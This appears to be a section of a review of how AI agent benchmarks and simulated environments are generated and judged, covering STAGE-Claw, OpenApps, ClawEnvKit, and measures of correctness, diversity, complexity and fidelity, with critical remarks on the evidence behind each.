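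It seems odd that technical faults affect agents less than rewording does. One reason may be that the faults and interface changes were fairly mild, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. GPT-4o may also have dropped a condition when rewording some tasks, which would make the models look more sensitive to wording than they are. The measure can also hide changes, because an agent that fails five tasks it used to pass and passes five it used to fail still scores 1.

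Agents that operate apps on a screen can be very sensitive to changes in the apps' appearance or text. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a map and a shop, and gave seven agents 15 short tasks such as adding an item to a to-do list. They ran the tasks in eight versions of the apps, with changes such as a dark theme, an ornate font or German text. Kimi-VL-3B's average success rate ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another, although agents were fairly consistent within a single version.

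That range runs from the worst to the best of eight versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical redesign. Some versions also contained misleading or adversarial text, which changes more than an app's appearance. Still, an evaluator who tested only one version could have reported almost any score in that range.

Such tests need many variants of an environment, and copying a replica of a real website takes a lot of memory. According to Ullrich and colleagues, a WebArena site can require over 100 gigabytes, while one copy of OpenApps needs less than ten megabytes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders replace fixed test sets with programs that generate tasks, so that an evaluator can rename fields or set the rate of faults.

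### How STAGE-Claw generates a task

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, automate most of the work of building an environment. Their system produces tasks for personal assistants that use a computer's files, email, calendar, reminders and notes. It works in five steps:

1. A person supplies a short hint that names a scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 imagines several situations, chooses one that is complex enough, and writes the instruction for the agent. The task must need at least three operations and at least two tools or sources of information.
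2. The model writes a setup guide with exact commands for creating the starting state, such as a folder of schedules and an inbox with conflicting updates.
3. It describes the target state in a document that the tested agent never sees.
4. It writes a scoring guide and a program that compares the computer's final state with the target. Another model judges the result only if this program can't run or can't read the state.
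5. A separate agent validates the task. It builds the starting state twice and compares the two copies, then checks that all the parts exist, that the scoring is objective and that the task is difficult enough.

The validating agent gives each task a score out of 100. Any task that scores below 80 goes back for repair with a list of its faults. On average, this took 2.67 rounds. Three people then reviewed 46 candidate tasks and rejected six, or about one in eight, because of problems the automatic checks had missed.

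Each accepted task cost $35 to $40 to build and took one to two hours. Running a model on a task cost between $0.17 and $6.55. The finished benchmark has 40 tasks. The average scores of 11 models ranged from 47.5 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 77.1 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Tests that use real applications expose some mistakes that text-only tests would miss. In one rollout, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good report on a company's competitors but saved the follow-up meetings in a file instead of adding them to the calendar. Liang and colleagues also ran two models on a version of the test in which the agent only describes its changes in text. They conclude that text-only tests overstate ability, because the models scored 4.8 and 6.9 points higher on that version.

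The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In seven of the 80 comparisons, the rollout in the real applications broke down, and the text version scored 77 points higher on average. Those seven cases account for more than the whole difference between the two versions. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so chance may explain some of the breakdowns.

Evaluators can also vary a generated task. For four tasks, Liang and colleagues moved key requirements into the agent's stored memory and then added irrelevant entries around them. Qwen3.5-Plus's average score fell from 67.3 to 44.0, although one task accounted for more than half the drop. With misleading entries, the average fell to 33.8.

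### Environments written as code and environments played by a network

In STAGE-Claw, a language model writes the setup, but ordinary software runs it. Li and colleagues call this symbolic synthesis in their survey. In neural synthesis, a neural network acts as the environment at every step. It may predict the next screen as an image, the next observation as a description in words, or a compressed numerical representation of what comes next.

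A neural network that simulates an environment can contradict the results of earlier actions, as can a language model that imitates a tool, whereas code applies the same rules every time. But a network can respond to almost any action, while an agent that tries to phone the airport will fail if a coded environment has no telephone. Networks are also useful where the rules are difficult to write down, such as those that determine how a road looks to a self-driving car.

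The survey recommends research on environments that combine code with neural networks. For instance, a simulated airline could keep its seat counts in code and use a network to write the customers' emails.

### Measuring the quality of an environment

Li and colleagues group the ways of judging generated environments under four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Measures for coded environments | Measures for neural environments |
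|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Do the environment and checker work, and can an agent solve the task? | Run the code and replay a known solution | Infer the agent's action from the generated video and compare it with the real one |
| Diversity | Do the environments differ from one another? | Compare the meaning of task descriptions, or count tools and task types | Generate several outcomes from one starting point and compare them |
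| Complexity | Is the difficulty suitable? | Count steps and tools, or test strong models and people | Count how many steps ahead the network predicts |
| Fidelity | Does it resemble the real system? | Ask experts, or compare the rules with the original intention | Compare images and motion with real recordings |

Li and colleagues consider fidelity, diversity and complexity under-researched. Correctness is easiest to measure because a program either runs or crashes, and a known solution either passes or fails. But a known solution passing doesn't show whether the checker would also accept a wrong one.

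The usual measures of diversity compare task descriptions, but tasks with different descriptions can test the same skill. For example, rebooking a flight and moving a dental appointment may both consist mainly of finding a record and changing its date. An evaluator could learn more by checking whether the same agents fail both tasks.

The number of steps in a task is a poor measure of its complexity, since renaming 50 files takes many steps but little thought. In neural environments, the number of steps the network predicts ahead measures the network's workload rather than the task's difficulty. Results from people or strong models measure difficulty more directly, but they go out of date as models improve.

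Some builders use expert review to check the fidelity of generated environments. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), one agent tested the environments and another repaired them, which left 450 candidates. Psychologists then checked whether these were plausible, consistent and faithful to the original task. After this review and the removal of duplicates, 394 remained.

Language-model reviewers are cheaper than human ones, but they may be too generous. In *RSI-Forge* (2026), a system that turns research papers into environments, three agents and a group of specialists with doctorates rated the same 90 environments from 1 to 5. The agents' ratings averaged 4.54 and the specialists' averaged 4.24. Without the most generous agent, the agents' average fell to 4.39. The specialists had seen how other agents scored in some of these environments, so their extra evidence may explain part of the gap. Only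 one specialist rated each environment, so the study couldn't measure how much specialists disagree.

### A thousand environments from one generator

Generation can be far cheaper than in STAGE-Claw. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 1,040 environments for personal assistants at a total cost of $80, or about eight cents each. They wrote a grading program and a set of simulated services, such as email, that all the environments share, so the model only has to write a task, some starting data and a list of checks for each one.

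Generating more tasks can add little variety. ClawEnvKit's generated set has ten times as many tasks as the 104 in Claw-Eval, a human-written benchmark, but it covers the same 24 categories and uses 15 services instead of 19.

Environments that share a design also share its weaknesses. In ClawEnvKit, a quarter of the calls to simulated services return an error, and recovering from these errors counts for 20% of the score. All eight models got 100% on this part, so it didn't distinguish them in any of the 1,040 environments. Another rule sets the whole score to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action or writes a forbidden word. Claude Opus 4.6 completed slightly more of the work than the small model GPT-5-nano but broke this rule more often, so it scored 52.4 to GPT-5-nano's 54.9. If the generator tends to forbid harmless words, using it to make more environments won't correct the ranking.

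A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose each environment misjudges an agent by some amount, and these errors have a correlation of *r* between any two environments from the same generator. Then *n* environments are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of just 0.05, 104 environments are worth about 17 and 1,040 are worth about 20. No number from that generator could be worth more than 20. But if ten unrelated generators produced 104 environments each, the same total would be worth about 169. More generators help here for the same reason that pooling benchmarks helped in the HAL data.

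The tasks in STAGE-Claw suggest that a generator can return to familiar themes even when the hints vary. "Config Drift Detector" sounds like a task about software settings, but the agent has to sort out requests for meeting rooms. In "Notebook Productionizer" it turns meeting notes into calendar events, and in "Onboarding Repo Guide" it arranges a project meeting. The people who wrote the hints may have intended more variety than the benchmark contains.

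Li and colleagues also compared ClawEnvKit's full set with a smaller set of 104 environments. They report that scores differ by less than 2% for every model and harness, but their tables show larger differences. MiniMax M2.5 ranked last on the full set with 43.6 and fifth on the smaller one with 51.4. Even close agreement would show only that the generator's output is consistent, because both sets came from the same generator.

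### Comparing generated and human-built environments

The published comparisons mostly rate how good the tasks look. A language model rated ClawEnvKit's generated tasks slightly above Claw-Eval's for clarity (3.54 against 3.38) and for how well the task, tools and scoring fit together (0.59 against 0.51). Li and colleagues point out that the model could read the generated scoring rules but not Claw-Eval's grading code, which could explain the higher rating for fit. They didn't compare how the same agents score or rank on the two benchmarks.

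*AutoSciBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave generated science benchmarks higher average ratings than human-built ones in every domain. The same two models had produced the generated benchmarks. Their ratings showed the same overall pattern, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge, but both may give higher ratings to text written the way language models write.

As with replicas, agreement in agents' scores and rankings would be better evidence. An evaluator could check whether scores on the same tasks differ more between generated and human-built environments than between environments built by two different people. *WorkWorlds* gives a first estimate of the difference between human builders. When agents moved from one expert's environment to the other's, the pass rate for the same task changed by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Each agent worked only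 twice in each environment, so some of that difference is probably due to chance.

In the same study, all three agents kept their overall rank when they moved from the full simulated company to the experts' smaller environments, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Evaluators should check the gaps between agents as well as their order, because a company deciding whether the better agent is worth a higher price would need to know which gap to expect.
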